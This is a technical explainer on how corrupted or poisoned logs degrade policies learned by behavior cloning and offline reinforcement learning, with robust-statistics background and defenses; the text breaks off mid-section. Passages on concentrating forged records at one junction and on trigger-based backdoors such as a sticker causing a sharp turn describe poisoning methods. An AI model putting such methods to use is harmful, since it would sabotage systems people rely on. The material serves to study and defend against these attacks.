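# How Much Corrupted Data It Takes to Subvert a Policy Learned from Logs

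## Logs, learned policies and ways to measure corruption

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation a machine can face. Engineers can write one by hand, or let the machine find one by trial and error. A computer can also learn a policy from stored records of earlier behavior, without taking any new actions. This is useful where experiments are slow or dangerous, as in driving and medicine, but the learner depends entirely on the records. Some of them will be wrong, because a sensor failed, an operator was tired, or someone with access to the files altered them to make the policy fail. How many wrong records a policy can withstand depends a good deal on how one counts them and defines failure.

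### A robot that learns from driving logs

As an example, a small delivery robot carries parcels across a campus. At each step the robot is in a state, which consists of its position, camera images and battery charge. It takes an action, such as turning left or stopping, and ends up in a next state. A run earns a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. Over some weeks, human operators drive the robot by remote control while a computer stores every step in a log. A record is one stored step, with its state, action, reward and next state. A trajectory is the sequence of records from one run, and the horizon, written H, is the number of steps in a run. In this example, the log holds 100 runs of 100 steps each, or 10,000 records.

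The value of a policy π is the total reward that it earns in an average run:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

For the robot, a policy's value is the chance that the parcel arrives. The usual score for a learned policy is its suboptimality gap, the value of some comparison policy minus the value of the learned one. If the comparison policy delivers 90% of parcels and the learned policy 70%, the gap is 0.2. The gap therefore depends on which comparison policy is used. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) allows any comparison policy, while *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the best policy for the uncorrupted task.

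Behavior cloning treats the logged actions as examples to imitate. It ignores the rewards and looks for the policy under which those actions are most probable. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, write this as minimizing the average of −log π(a | s) over all records, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. If the operators went left at a fork in 90 of 100 records, a sufficiently flexible policy will learn to go left there 90% of the time.

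Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, so it can in principle do better than the people who made the log. For example, it can join the good first half of one operator's run to the good second half of another's. Many of its methods work backward from the last step, estimating the value of an action as the reward that followed it plus the estimated value of the state it led to. A false reward near the end of a route therefore distorts the estimates for all the steps that lead there. It has no effect on behavior cloning, which doesn't use rewards, but a false action can distort what either method learns.

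Neither method can learn much about places that the log leaves out. If no operator ever drove behind the library, any estimate for that path is guesswork. Coverage is how well the log represents the states and actions that a good policy would visit. Where coverage is thin, the standard precaution is pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions with few records so that the policy does not choose an action just because its value was overestimated by chance. Ye and colleagues note that, with pessimism, the theory for clean data requires the log to cover only one good policy, not everything the robot could do.

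### Models of corruption

The oldest model in use here bears the name of the statistician Peter Huber. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics* defines it as a mixture:

X = (1 − ε)D + εE

Each record comes from the clean distribution D with probability 1 − ε and from an error distribution E with probability ε, which is called the contamination level. The learner knows nothing about E. Bad records appear at random points in the log, and whoever creates them chooses E without seeing the clean data.

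A stronger adversary inspects all the clean samples, then replaces up to a fraction ε of them with arbitrary values. The chapter's term for this is the strong contamination model. Zhang and colleagues apply it to logs with rewards, where the adversary may replace any εN of the N records with any state, action, reward and next state. Liu, Tang and colleagues do the same for demonstrations without rewards and require ε to be below 0.5.

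Huber's mixture and replacement can leave very different data at the same contamination level. Suppose that 100 of the robot's 10,000 records come from one rail crossing, and that ε is 1%. Under Huber's mixture, if the error distribution produces only crossing records, the data will contain about 100 forged records of the crossing and about 99 genuine ones. Under replacement, the adversary can overwrite exactly the 100 genuine records, leaving no genuine record of the crossing.

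A count of bad records also doesn't show how bad each one is. Ye and colleagues measure this with a cumulative corruption budget, ζ. For each record, they take the reward plus next-state value that the true world would give on average and compare it with the same sum in the tampered world. The budget adds up the absolute differences over all n trajectories and all H steps. To relate ζ to a fraction of corrupted records, they set ε = ζ/(nH). In the robot's log, a budget of 100 covers 100 records that are each off by a full point, or 10,000 records that are each off by 0.01. A slightly miscalibrated sensor that affects every record would count as 100% contamination under replacement but would use only a modest budget here.

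Their adversary also acts at a different time. It changes the reward and the next state during the run, before the person or program collecting the data sees them, so one false reading can change the rest of the run. Someone who edits the file afterwards changes only the records edited. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to define two kinds of poisoning. In transition-level poisoning, the adversary edits single records after collection, and corruption is measured by the number of records changed. In trajectory-level poisoning, the adversary interferes during collection, and the measure is the number of trajectories changed, since any number of steps in a run may have changed as a result.

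*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) also counts trajectories, but it counts those that appear in only one of the two versions of the log. Adding or deleting a trajectory counts as 1. Replacing one counts as 2, because the old trajectory disappears and a new one appears. Liu, Cullen and colleagues count such an alteration as a single change, so an attack of size 10 by their measure can be size 20 by COPA's.

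The last model needs no forged records at all. In it the demonstrator is imperfect. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, start from a clean expert policy π* and suppose that the learner only ever sees a noisy version of it:

π*_η = (1 − η)π* + ην

At each step, with probability η, the demonstrator draws an action from a noise distribution ν instead of acting as the clean expert would. The noise rate η resembles ε in Huber's mixture, but here the noise also affects later records. A noisy action at step 10 changes where the robot is at step 11, and the remaining records accurately describe a run that has gone off course. The learner still has to match the clean expert without ever observing that expert.

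### Malice and poor quality

A worst-case guarantee covers accidents as well as attacks. If it holds against an adversary who may replace 5% of the records, it also holds when a faulty camera spoils the same 5%. However, the guaranteed figure may be much more pessimistic than what accidents would cause. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* points out that estimation typically becomes much easier when the errors are random and their source is well understood, because the statistician can cancel out predictable errors.

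Accidental errors are not rare, though. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected error rates reported by practitioners: about 10% "wild shots" in engineering data, 8–12% gross errors in a spot check of a clinic's medical data, and 5% certain errors plus another 2% suspected ones in a comparison of seismogram readings. Hampel concluded that 5–10% wrong values were the rule rather than the exception. These figures come from hand-made measurements half a century ago, so they are not an estimate for robot logs, but they make it reasonable to plan for a contamination level of a few percent even without an attacker.

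Poor driving differs from false recording, and whether it counts as corruption depends on the learner. If an operator steers the robot into a ditch and the log correctly records the wrong turn, the ditch and the missing reward, offline reinforcement learning can use the record as evidence that the turn was a mistake. Behavior cloning would learn to copy the turn. A log full of clumsy but accurately recorded runs may therefore have a contamination level of zero for offline reinforcement learning and a substantial noise rate for behavior cloning.

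### The breakdown point

In robust statistics, the breakdown point measures how much bad data an estimate can tolerate. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in his 1968 doctoral thesis and named it in print in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, credited a 1967 paper by J. L. Hodges on the "tolerance of extreme values" as the inspiration. The original definition concerns very large samples and uses a technical distance between distributions. The version that most people now have in mind applies to a finite list of numbers and is the smallest fraction of the data that someone must replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace this version to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

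Hampel's 1973 survey contains a real sample that serves well as an illustration. The ten numbers, given here from the largest down, are the differences in effect between two sleeping drugs:

4.6, 2.4, 1.8, 1.4, 1.3, 1.3, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.0

The ten values have a mean of 1.58 and a median, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, of 1.30. Replacing the 4.6 with 1,000 raises the mean to 101.12 but leaves the median at 1.30. A larger false value would raise the mean further, without limit. One false value can do this even in a sample of a million, so the breakdown point of the mean tends to zero as the sample grows.

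If an adversary replaces the four largest numbers with 1,000, the median does not change. Replacing the four smallest does more damage, because it leaves 2.4 and 4.6 in the middle and makes the median 3.5. That is a poor estimate, but it is still within the range of the genuine data, and four false values cannot push it outside that range, however large they are. Five replacements can. At least one of the two middle values is then 1,000, and the median is above 500. The breakdown point of the median is therefore 5 out of 10. For n numbers it is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, and this is one half or just above it.

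The move from 1.30 to 3.5 shows how little the breakdown point guarantees. It is the fraction of corrupted data at which an estimate can become worthless, but smaller fractions can still do plenty of harm. If a fraction ε of a sample lies far out on one side and the rest follows a normal distribution, the median shifts by about 0.013 standard deviations at ε = 1%, by 0.14 at 10% and by 0.97 at 40%. Hampel's description of the breakdown point as a "weak and simple, but important" measure seems about right.

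The breakdown point also has to be adapted for policies. The robot's value lies between 0 and 1, so corruption can't push it arbitrarily far. The nearest equivalent is the fraction of bad records that forces the worst possible policy, one that never delivers a parcel. Most people would call the robot broken well before that, so most theoretical papers on policies report how large the suboptimality gap can become at each contamination level and treat complete breakdown as the extreme case.

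### Why one half is a ceiling

The median's limit of one half applies to every learning method. Suppose a robot at a fork must go left in one possible world and right in another. Every genuine record reads "left" in the first world and "right" in the second, and in each world an adversary reverses half of them. Both logs are then half "left" and half "right", so the learner cannot tell which world it is in, and whatever it does at the fork is wrong in one of them. More records, a cleverer algorithm or a faster computer would not help.

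*Introduction to Robust Statistics* proves the general statement in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If an adversary can both remove and insert data, no algorithm can reliably tell apart two distributions at a distance of 2ε or less. The proof is that an equal mixture of the two is a corrupted version of either. The distance between two distributions is never more than 1, so at ε = 1/2 no two can be reliably told apart.

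When the choice is closer, less corruption is enough. Suppose that good drivers go left at a fork 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, perhaps because the better route depends on traffic that the log does not record. The distance between those worlds is 0.2, and an adversary who can replace 10% of the records at the fork can make the two worlds look identical. Under Huber's mixture, where the adversary can only insert records, doing so requires a contamination level of one sixth, or about 17%.

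The argument depends on corrupted records that look like correct records from a world where a different action is right. Errors spread over many wrong actions do far less harm. Suppose the robot has ten possible actions and the log shows the right one in only 30% of the records at some junction. If the other 70% are spread evenly over the nine wrong actions, each appears in just under 8% of the records, so the right action is still the most common. Sriraman and colleagues accordingly allow any noise rate below 1 when the learner knows both η and the noise distribution. Either that knowledge or a small set of records that someone has checked by hand gives the learner information from outside the log, which can distinguish the two worlds at the fork.

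The ceiling applies to the evidence that bears on a particular decision, which may be a small part of the log. Under Huber's mixture with a contamination level of just 1%, forged records made up slightly more than half of the evidence at the rail crossing. The learner therefore can't reliably choose the right action there unless it can apply what it knows from other places.

### Converting records into trajectories

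A small percentage of bad records can be spread across a much larger percentage of trajectories. If a fraction ε of the records is bad in a log of n trajectories with H steps each, there are εnH bad records. If each is in a different trajectory, a fraction εH of the trajectories contain a bad record. When εH is 1 or more, every trajectory can contain one. In the robot's log, which has 100 steps per trajectory, 1% of the records is enough to reach every trajectory. With 1,000 steps per trajectory, 0.1% would be enough.

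The same 100 bad records can also all be in one trajectory. The table compares the two extremes for the log of 100 trajectories and 10,000 records.

| Way of counting | All 100 bad records in one trajectory | One bad record in each trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of records | 1% | 1% |
| Share of trajectories | 1% | 100% |
| Trajectory changes, as Liu, Cullen and colleagues count | 1 | 100 |
| Trajectory changes, as Wu and colleagues count | 2 | 200 |
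| Cumulative budget ζ, if each record is off by a full point | 100 | 100 |

Random errors fall in between. If each record has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-step trajectory contains no errors with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so around 63 of the 100 trajectories contain at least one error. The same calculation applies to a demonstrator with a noise rate of 1%.

This does not make either unit better than the other, but a figure such as "robust to 1% corruption" has no definite meaning unless the unit is stated. In the right-hand column, a method that discards every suspicious trajectory would be left with almost no data, while a method that weighs each record separately could still use 99% of the log. A guarantee for a fixed number of poisoned trajectories holds however many of their steps are false. It is therefore strong against an adversary who controls a few operators,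 but of little use against one who can make one small edit in every file.

### What counts as failure

The most common measure of harm is the drop in average reward. For the robot, the suboptimality gap is how many fewer parcels it delivers. Liu, Cullen and colleagues define a guarantee on reward as a lower bound that holds, with a stated probability, for the expected reward of any policy trained on a log with at most r changes.

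A policy can have a high average reward and still fail disastrously in rare situations, however. Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in front of the robot in one run out of 200, and that poisoned records have taught the policy not to brake. Even if every such run ends without a delivery, the average reward falls by at most 0.005. For cases like this, Wu and colleagues, who also use the example of braking for pedestrians, define a guarantee for a single state: the policy takes the same action there whether it learned from the clean log or from any log within the permitted amount of poisoning. This is stricter than a floor on reward because a switch between two equally short paths would count as a failure, although no parcel is lost. It is also looser because it doesn't require the action to be a good one. If the policy learned from the clean log fails to brake, the guarantee means that a policy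 learned from a poisoned log also fails to brake.

The hardest failure to find is one that appears only when a trigger is present. An adversary adds records that pair a yellow sticker on a gate with a sharp turn into the road. A policy that learns this association has a backdoor. It still delivers parcels at the normal rate and brakes where it should, so a tester who never puts up a yellow sticker has no reason to suspect anything. Wu and colleagues credit Kiourti and others (2020) with showing that such attacks are effective in reinforcement learning. The learner is even worse off here than at the rail crossing, where it had 99 genuine records to set against the forged ones under Huber's mixture. The clean log contains no yellow stickers, so every record that shows one comes from the adversary, however small a share of the whole log those records are.

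## What plain imitation does with bad demonstrations

Behavior cloning cannot distinguish good records from bad ones, so it fits them all. Bad records can ruin one cloned policy and leave another unharmed, depending largely on how the policy picks its actions and where in the log the bad records lie.

### The clone learns the mixture

Consider one state that the delivery robot visits often, and let p(a) be the share of its records there that show action a. The log loss at that state splits into two parts:

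−Σ p(a) log π(a | s) = entropy(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The entropy depends only on the data. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the logged shares, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The best possible clone therefore reproduces the shares exactly, bad records included. If a fraction ε of the records at the state come from a bad source ν and the rest from a good demonstrator π*, the clone learns

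π̂(a | s) = (1 − ε)π*(a | s) + εν(a | s)

Log loss heavily penalizes a policy that ignores the bad demonstrations. If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.01%, it incurs a loss of 9.2 on every record of that action, compared with 0.1 on a record of an action to which it gives a probability of 90%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the equivalent result for a group of demonstrators. With unlimited data and a model that can fit any function, the clone is the average of the group, and its expected reward cannot exceed the best member's. *AWLS* (2026) describes the same mixing in a test on simulated robot-hand tasks. Added noise cut an expert's success rate from nearly 100% to below 20%, and a clone trained on 50 clean and 50 noisy demonstrations produced movements spread over both kinds.

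A flexible network trained on a finite log can do worse than averaging its data. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that clones tend to overfit noisy demonstrations. If a state appears only once in the log, a single bad record may determine what the clone does there.

Suppose 1% of the logged actions at every state are bad, and the robot learns this mixture perfectly and samples its actions from it. As with random errors in the log, about 63% of its 100-step runs then contain at least one bad action. If one bad action is enough to lose the parcel, the robot delivers about 37% of the time. This makes it as unreliable as the operators if they made those mistakes themselves, but much worse than them if someone edited the log afterwards, since the operators may have delivered every parcel.

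The robot could instead always take the most likely action. An error rate of 1%, 10% or even 40% at every state then has no effect, because the right action still has a majority everywhere. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues show that lowering a model's "temperature", which shifts probability toward its most likely outputs, amounts to taking a majority vote among the demonstrators. They trained models on online chess games between players below a chosen rating. With the temperature close to zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both played at about 1500.

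For the first of these models, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position. In some positions the gain was more than 5 points, which suggests that a few critical moves accounted for much of the improvement. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that its data were too uniform, since a vote can only remove mistakes that the voters don't share. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states more directly that the demonstrators' errors must be uncorrelated. If most of the robot's operators cut the same corner, a policy that picks the most likely action will cut it too.

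### Steering angles and other continuous actions

Many robots choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle, and their designers often train the clone with squared loss. The prediction that minimizes squared loss is the mean of the logged actions. If the good records at a state have a mean of μ and a fraction ε of bad records has a mean of b, the clone's output is

(1 − ε)μ + εb = μ + ε(b − μ)

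When a policy learns the average of the recorded actions, its error is proportional to the contamination level. If the correct steering angle is 0° and 10% of the records have 40° instead, the robot steers at 4°. Even a small share of bad records changes the result, whereas a policy that picks the most likely action is unaffected until that share passes a threshold.

The error is also unbounded if the false values are unbounded, because the clone, like the mean, has a breakdown point of zero. Liu, Tang and colleagues give this fragility as their reason for replacing the average in the cloning loss, and they found that an ordinary clone's reward on a simulated hopping task dropped drastically as the contamination level rose toward 20%. A real steering system has limits, so a check that rejects impossible angles caps the shift at ε times the permitted range, but it does not remove the 4° error.

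Averaging can also turn good records into a bad action. If half the operators steer left of a tree and half steer right, the average action steers straight into it. Clones that predict several separate clusters of actions avoid this. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) replaced such a clone with one that predicts a single action, and success on a two-armed task with demonstrations from several human operators fell by 58% in relative terms.

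### Concentration on a few states

A majority vote protects the robot only while the bad records are spread out. Suppose 20 of the log's 10,000 records (0.2%) come from one junction, one from each of 20 runs, and the robot turned left in all of them. Relabeling 10 of these records (0.1% of the log) as "right" ties the vote. Relabeling an eleventh makes the clone turn right every time, and up to 20% of all deliveries fail. If the genuine records had been split 12 to 8, relabeling two (0.02% of the log) would have tied the vote.

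If each run has H steps and a share q of runs pass through a state once, that state accounts for q/H of the records. Relabeling just over half of those records corrupts about q/(2H) of the log and can lower the success rate by up to q. On a 100-step task, the drop can be up to 200 times the share of records corrupted.

The table compares spread-out and concentrated errors for the same log of 100 runs. It assumes that the genuine records all agree, that every run crosses the junction once, and that the clone treats each state separately.

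| Wrong labels | Share of the log | Runs with a wrong action, if the clone samples | Runs with a wrong action, if it takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 at every state | 1% | 63% | 0% |
| 51 of the 100 records at one junction | 0.51% | 51% | 100% |

A neural network doesn't treat each state separately, so correct records from similar junctions may outweigh the false ones, or the false ones may also lead to wrong actions at the similar junctions. The calculation shows how little corruption can be enough, but it doesn't predict how much a particular network would need.

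*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared two kinds of defect in a small simulation of an arm that carries an object to a goal. In both experiments 40% of the demonstrations were defective, and every policy learned from 150 demonstrations. Defects such as shaky movements, detours and early endings lowered success from 72.0% to 55.3%. Opening the gripper while carrying the object, a single kind of wrong action at a decisive moment, lowered it from 62.7% to 36.0%. Bedi's explanation is that shaking averages out as demonstrations accumulate, while a specific wrong action at a specific point does not.

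That seems right in principle, but the 17-point loss shows that much of the first kind of damage did not average out in a dataset of this size. The experiments used only three random seeds, and the two results for clean data differ by 9 points, so the gap between the two kinds of defect is suggestive at best.

### How one mistake leads to others

After a wrong turn, the robot may be in an alley where no operator ever drove. The log doesn't show how to get out, so the clone has to guess, and each bad guess takes it further from anything in the log. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) give a driving example in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*. Accelerating on a straight road may be harmless, but accelerating in a sharp bend can put the car in an unfamiliar situation where its errors multiply.

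A simple calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose that a task pays 1 point for every correct step and that the clone errs with probability δ at each step while it is still on familiar ground. If an error cost only the step on which it occurred, the expected loss would be δH. If the clone never recovers, an error at step t costs all H − t + 1 remaining points, and the expected loss is at most

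δ(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = δH(H + 1)/2

With H = 100 and δ = 1%, errors that affect only one step reduce the score by 1 point out of 100. Errors without recovery reduce it by about 37 points, counting only the first error in each run. The delivery robot earns at most 1 point per run, so its loss cannot exceed δH.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that no learner with only demonstrations can avoid the factor of H² in the worst case. At a state that no demonstration reaches, the learner has no data on what the expert would do or where any action leads. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the growth can even be exponential for clones with continuous actions. These results concern clean demonstrations, and bad records make the error worse by raising δ.

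Some deviations in a log are useful. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) study data collection in which noise disturbs the expert's actions and the expert keeps correcting course. The log then shows how to recover from small errors, and they prove that under suitable conditions this keeps errors from growing exponentially. A run that drifts toward the curb and returns to the path can teach the robot how to recover, which a perfect run cannot, provided that the log contains the right action for each state along the way.

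### Demonstrations of mixed quality

Human demonstrators mostly produce slow or clumsy runs rather than false ones. The standard data on this come from robomimic, Mandlekar and colleagues' benchmark of robot-arm tasks. Six operators recorded 50 demonstrations each for several simulated tasks, and the benchmark labels two operators "better", two "okay" and two "worse". In the Square task, the arm must place a square nut on a rod.

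A plain clone trained on 100 better Square demonstrations succeeded 58.7% of the time. Adding 100 worse ones lowered this to 46.7%. For a recurrent clone, which also uses a short history of its observations, the same addition raised success from 66.0% to 73.3%, probably because recent movements help the network distinguish the operators' styles, so it doesn't have to blend them.

Mandlekar and colleagues also made a harsher dataset, Can-Paired. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a run in which the arm puts a can in the right bin and another in which the operator deliberately makes it toss the can outside. Trained on this data, in which half the runs fail, the plain clone still succeeded 64% of the time and the recurrent one 70%. All these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best version of each policy found during training.

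*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same operators to measure how many worse demonstrations it takes to replace a better one. On Square, it took 1.55 with robomimic's time limit of 25 seconds but only 1.11 with 100 seconds, so most of the apparent damage was slowness that the clone had copied. On the Can task, which uses the same kind of bin placement without the deliberate failures, the figure fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so more of the harm remained when the clone had extra time.

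Mixing the two groups itself hurt performance. A half-and-half set for Square needed 13% more demonstrations than expected from the separate values of the two groups. With 100 demonstrations and a limit of 100 seconds, the mixed set gave 47% success, compared with 52% for a set of only worse demonstrations. Guo and colleagues consider this consistent with an explanation from earlier work, that operators who move at different speeds give conflicting actions for the same situation.

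The share of bad data again depends on whether one counts trajectories or training sequences. Worse demonstrations took almost twice as long on average, so when they made up half of the trajectories, they supplied 66% of the training sequences. However, giving every demonstration equal weight did not remove the extra harm from mixing.

### Removing harmful demonstrations

It is hard to tell which demonstrations do harm and should be deleted. Recent methods use influence functions, which estimate from a trained model's gradients how a result would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. This avoids retraining the model once for every example.

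In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to task success. They run the trained policy 25 to 100 times and mark each run as a success or a failure. For every action in those runs, they estimate how much each demonstration raised or lowered its probability. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful runs more likely, and badly if it made those in failed runs more likely. On Transport, robomimic's two-armed task, a policy trained on fewer than 33% of the 300 demonstrations outperformed the official version of the same type of policy.

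Agia and colleagues' tests on a real arm show that a log with no failed runs can still produce a useless policy. In one task, the arm had to tuck a bin under a receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place and the rest picked it up, but the clone learned only to slide. When the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution so that sliding no longer worked reliably, the clone failed every time. After they curated the demonstrations by influence, the policy succeeded 84–88% of the time.

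In another task, pulling a book from a shelf, the background color happened to correlate with the direction of the pull in the demonstrations. Removing half of the demonstrations, chosen by their influence, rebalanced the set, and success rose from 44% to 84%. Each rate is a rough estimate from 25 runs, but the improvements are too large to attribute to chance.

*Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no trial runs if a few demonstrations are known to be good. It scores each record by how closely its effect on the model resembles that of the most similar good record, averages the scores over each trajectory, and keeps the best trajectories. On Can-Paired, with ten good demonstrations, keeping 100 of the 200 trajectories gave 99.2% success, against 76.0% for the best competing method. On a real banana-grasping task with 60 successful and 40 failed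 demonstrations, keeping 60 gave 86.7%, against 56.7%. Selecting single records instead of whole trajectories worked less well because it tended to pick many similar moments, such as the grasp, and leave out the approach.

Filters based only on how a movement looks can be counterproductive. In Bedi's gripper experiment, the success rate was 27.3% with a filter for smooth movement and 36.0% with no filter, though three seeds are too few to confirm that the drop was real. The best filter, which also took into account where the arm went, raised the rate to 48.0%. In the bin task of Agia and colleagues, the more varied pick-up demonstrations received lower scores for general quality, even though the robot needed them.

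Even an accurate filter can do harm when data are scarce. Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration from the full Square set, with all six operators, lowered success, while about 15% of the data was enough for the easier task of lifting a cube. Guo and colleagues found that adding 40 worse demonstrations to a better set for Square helped about as much as adding 18 better ones. Deciding how many to remove is also hard. Lee and colleagues usually kept as many trajectories as there were successful ones in the log, but that number is unknown when nobody has labeled the runs. They also found that keeping too few reduced coverage.

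## Robust estimators for corrupted demonstrations

A learner can keep the whole log and change how it combines the records, instead of deleting suspicious demonstrations. Plain cloning minimizes an average loss, so it is as sensitive to corrupted records as a mean is. Robust methods replace the average with something closer to a median, or give each record its own weight. They handle scattered errors well, even numerous ones, but a large group of records with the same error can make them fail unless the learner has more information.

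### Robust Behavior Cloning

Robust Behavior Cloning, a method from Liu, Tang and colleagues, builds on median of means, an older technique that splits the data into random batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. A huge outlier distorts only the average of the batch that contains it, and distorted averages can't move the median far as long as they are a minority.

The obvious way to apply this to policies is to compute a policy's average loss in every batch and look for the policy with the lowest median. Liu, Tang and colleagues say this can work in practice, but for the sake of the theory they compare two policies instead. If ℓⱼ(π) is the average of −log π(a | s) over batch j, the method looks for

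π̂ = arg min over π of max over π′ of medianⱼ [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)]

Here π is a candidate and π′ a challenger. The difference in their losses is positive in batches that the challenger fits better, so no challenger beats a good candidate by much in the median batch. Taking the difference also cancels loss that both policies share. If a batch contains several forks where even good drivers choose differently, both policies have a high loss, but the difference can still be small.

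Solving this exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the algorithm approximates it by repeating four steps:

1. Shuffle the records and split them into batches of b records.
2. Compute the loss difference between the two policies in every batch.
3. Find the batch with the median difference.
4. Using that batch alone, adjust π to lower the difference and π′ to raise it.

Because the records are shuffled, a genuine record that shares a batch with a forged one can still be selected in the next round. Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, found that drawing new random batches at each step considerably improved an earlier algorithm of this type. The selections also help to find bad data. *Robust classification via MOM minimization* (2018) treats records as outliers if the algorithm rarely selects them.

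### How large the batches can be

Each forged record can spoil at most one batch. If a share ε of N records is forged and each batch holds b records, there are εN forged records and N/b batches, so at most a share εb of the batches is spoiled. Liu, Tang and colleagues require b ≤ 1/(3ε), which limits this share to one third. At a contamination level of 10%, the limit on b is 3.33, so a batch can hold at most three records. With batches of three, a log of 60,000 records has 20,000 batches. The 6,000 forged records can spoil at most 6,000 of them, leaving at least 14,000, or 70%, clean.

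Above a contamination level of 1/6, the rule allows only single-record batches, and above 1/3 no batch size satisfies it. Liu, Tang and colleagues state their theorems for any level below 1/2, but the theorems include this condition, which cannot be met between 1/3 and 1/2.

Single-record batches also change what the method learns, because it no longer averages losses before taking the median. Suppose good drivers go left at a fork 60% of the time. A policy that always goes left has a lower loss than the true 60/40 policy on 60% of the records there, so it wins the median comparison even though it misdescribes the drivers. This does no harm if the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

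The limit of 1/(3ε) on batch size assumes the worst case, in which every forged record lands in a different batch. Random shuffling makes that unlikely. *K-bMOM* (2020), a paper on clustering, shows that a randomly drawn batch of b records is more likely than not to be clean if (1 − ε)ᵇ is above 1/2. This rule allows batches about twice as large.

| Contamination level | Largest batch under b ≤ 1/(3ε) | Share of clean batches, at least | Largest batch under the random-draw rule |
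|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 67% | 68 |
| 5% | 6 | 70% | 13 |
| 10% | 3 | 70% | 6 |
| 20% | 1 | 80% | 3 |
| 40% | none | – | 1 |

Larger batches average out more of the ordinary variation. In classification experiments, *Robust classification via MOM minimization* reports the best predictions with about twice as many batches as outliers, or about five records per batch at 10% contamination.

### What the theorems guarantee

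The theorems multiply a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this quantity serves as the horizon. For γ = 0.99, it is 100. The theorems also assume a finite set Π of possible policies that includes the expert's.

The first theorem bounds the distance between the learned policy and the expert's. With probability at least 1 − c₁δ, where c₁ is a constant, the squared total variation distance, averaged over the states that the expert visits, is

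O(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ)

where τ is the value of the min-max objective for the policy that the method returns. The second theorem turns this into a bound on the suboptimality gap:

J(expert) − J(learned) ≤ O((1/(1 − γ)²) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ))

The term with N is the same as for plain cloning on clean data and shrinks as the log grows, which is the basis for the claim that robustness doesn't reduce statistical accuracy. But more data doesn't reduce τ, which Liu, Tang and colleagues put at order 1/b, which they equate with order ε, plus the optimizer's shortfall. With a million possible policies, δ = 1% and 60,000 records, the statistical term is about 0.0003, so contamination above roughly 0.03% outweighs it.

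Robust estimators normally have a residual error of this kind. Lecué and Lerasle prove that, once outliers exceed a certain number, the error of their estimators is on the order of the outliers' share of the data. The bound becomes weak when this error is converted into lost reward. If the statistical term is negligible, the second bound scales as √ε/(1 − γ)². No policy can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if √ε is below 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, ignoring constants, that means a contamination level below 0.01%, or 6 records in 60,000. At 10% contamination, the bound is about 3,200, though the largest possible loss is 100. Without the square root, the threshold would still be only 1%.

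The proof has a gap as well. To get an error that shrinks with N, it multiplies the loss in a single batch by N/b, which gives three records the weight of 60,000. It then treats the average of a power as equal to the power of the average, but the first is generally larger, and the argument needs the opposite inequality. The proof also applies a bound for clean batches to the median batch, which may contain a forged record. It therefore doesn't establish the theorem, though some version of the theorem may well be true.

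Liu, Tang and colleagues suggest that a user can certify the policy from the value of τ at the end of training. This certification requires the best possible challenger. If gradient ascent finds a weaker one, the observed value will be too low and the policy will look closer to the expert's than it is. The distance is also an average over the expert's states, so it gives little protection at a rarely visited junction where the forged records are concentrated.

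### Experiments with random errors

The experiments are far more encouraging than the bounds. Liu, Tang and colleagues used four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Ant), with 60,000 records from a trained expert for each robot. They replaced the actions in up to 20% of the records, chosen at random, with either extreme values of −1 or 1 or random values in between. They measured each policy's reward over 20 trials.

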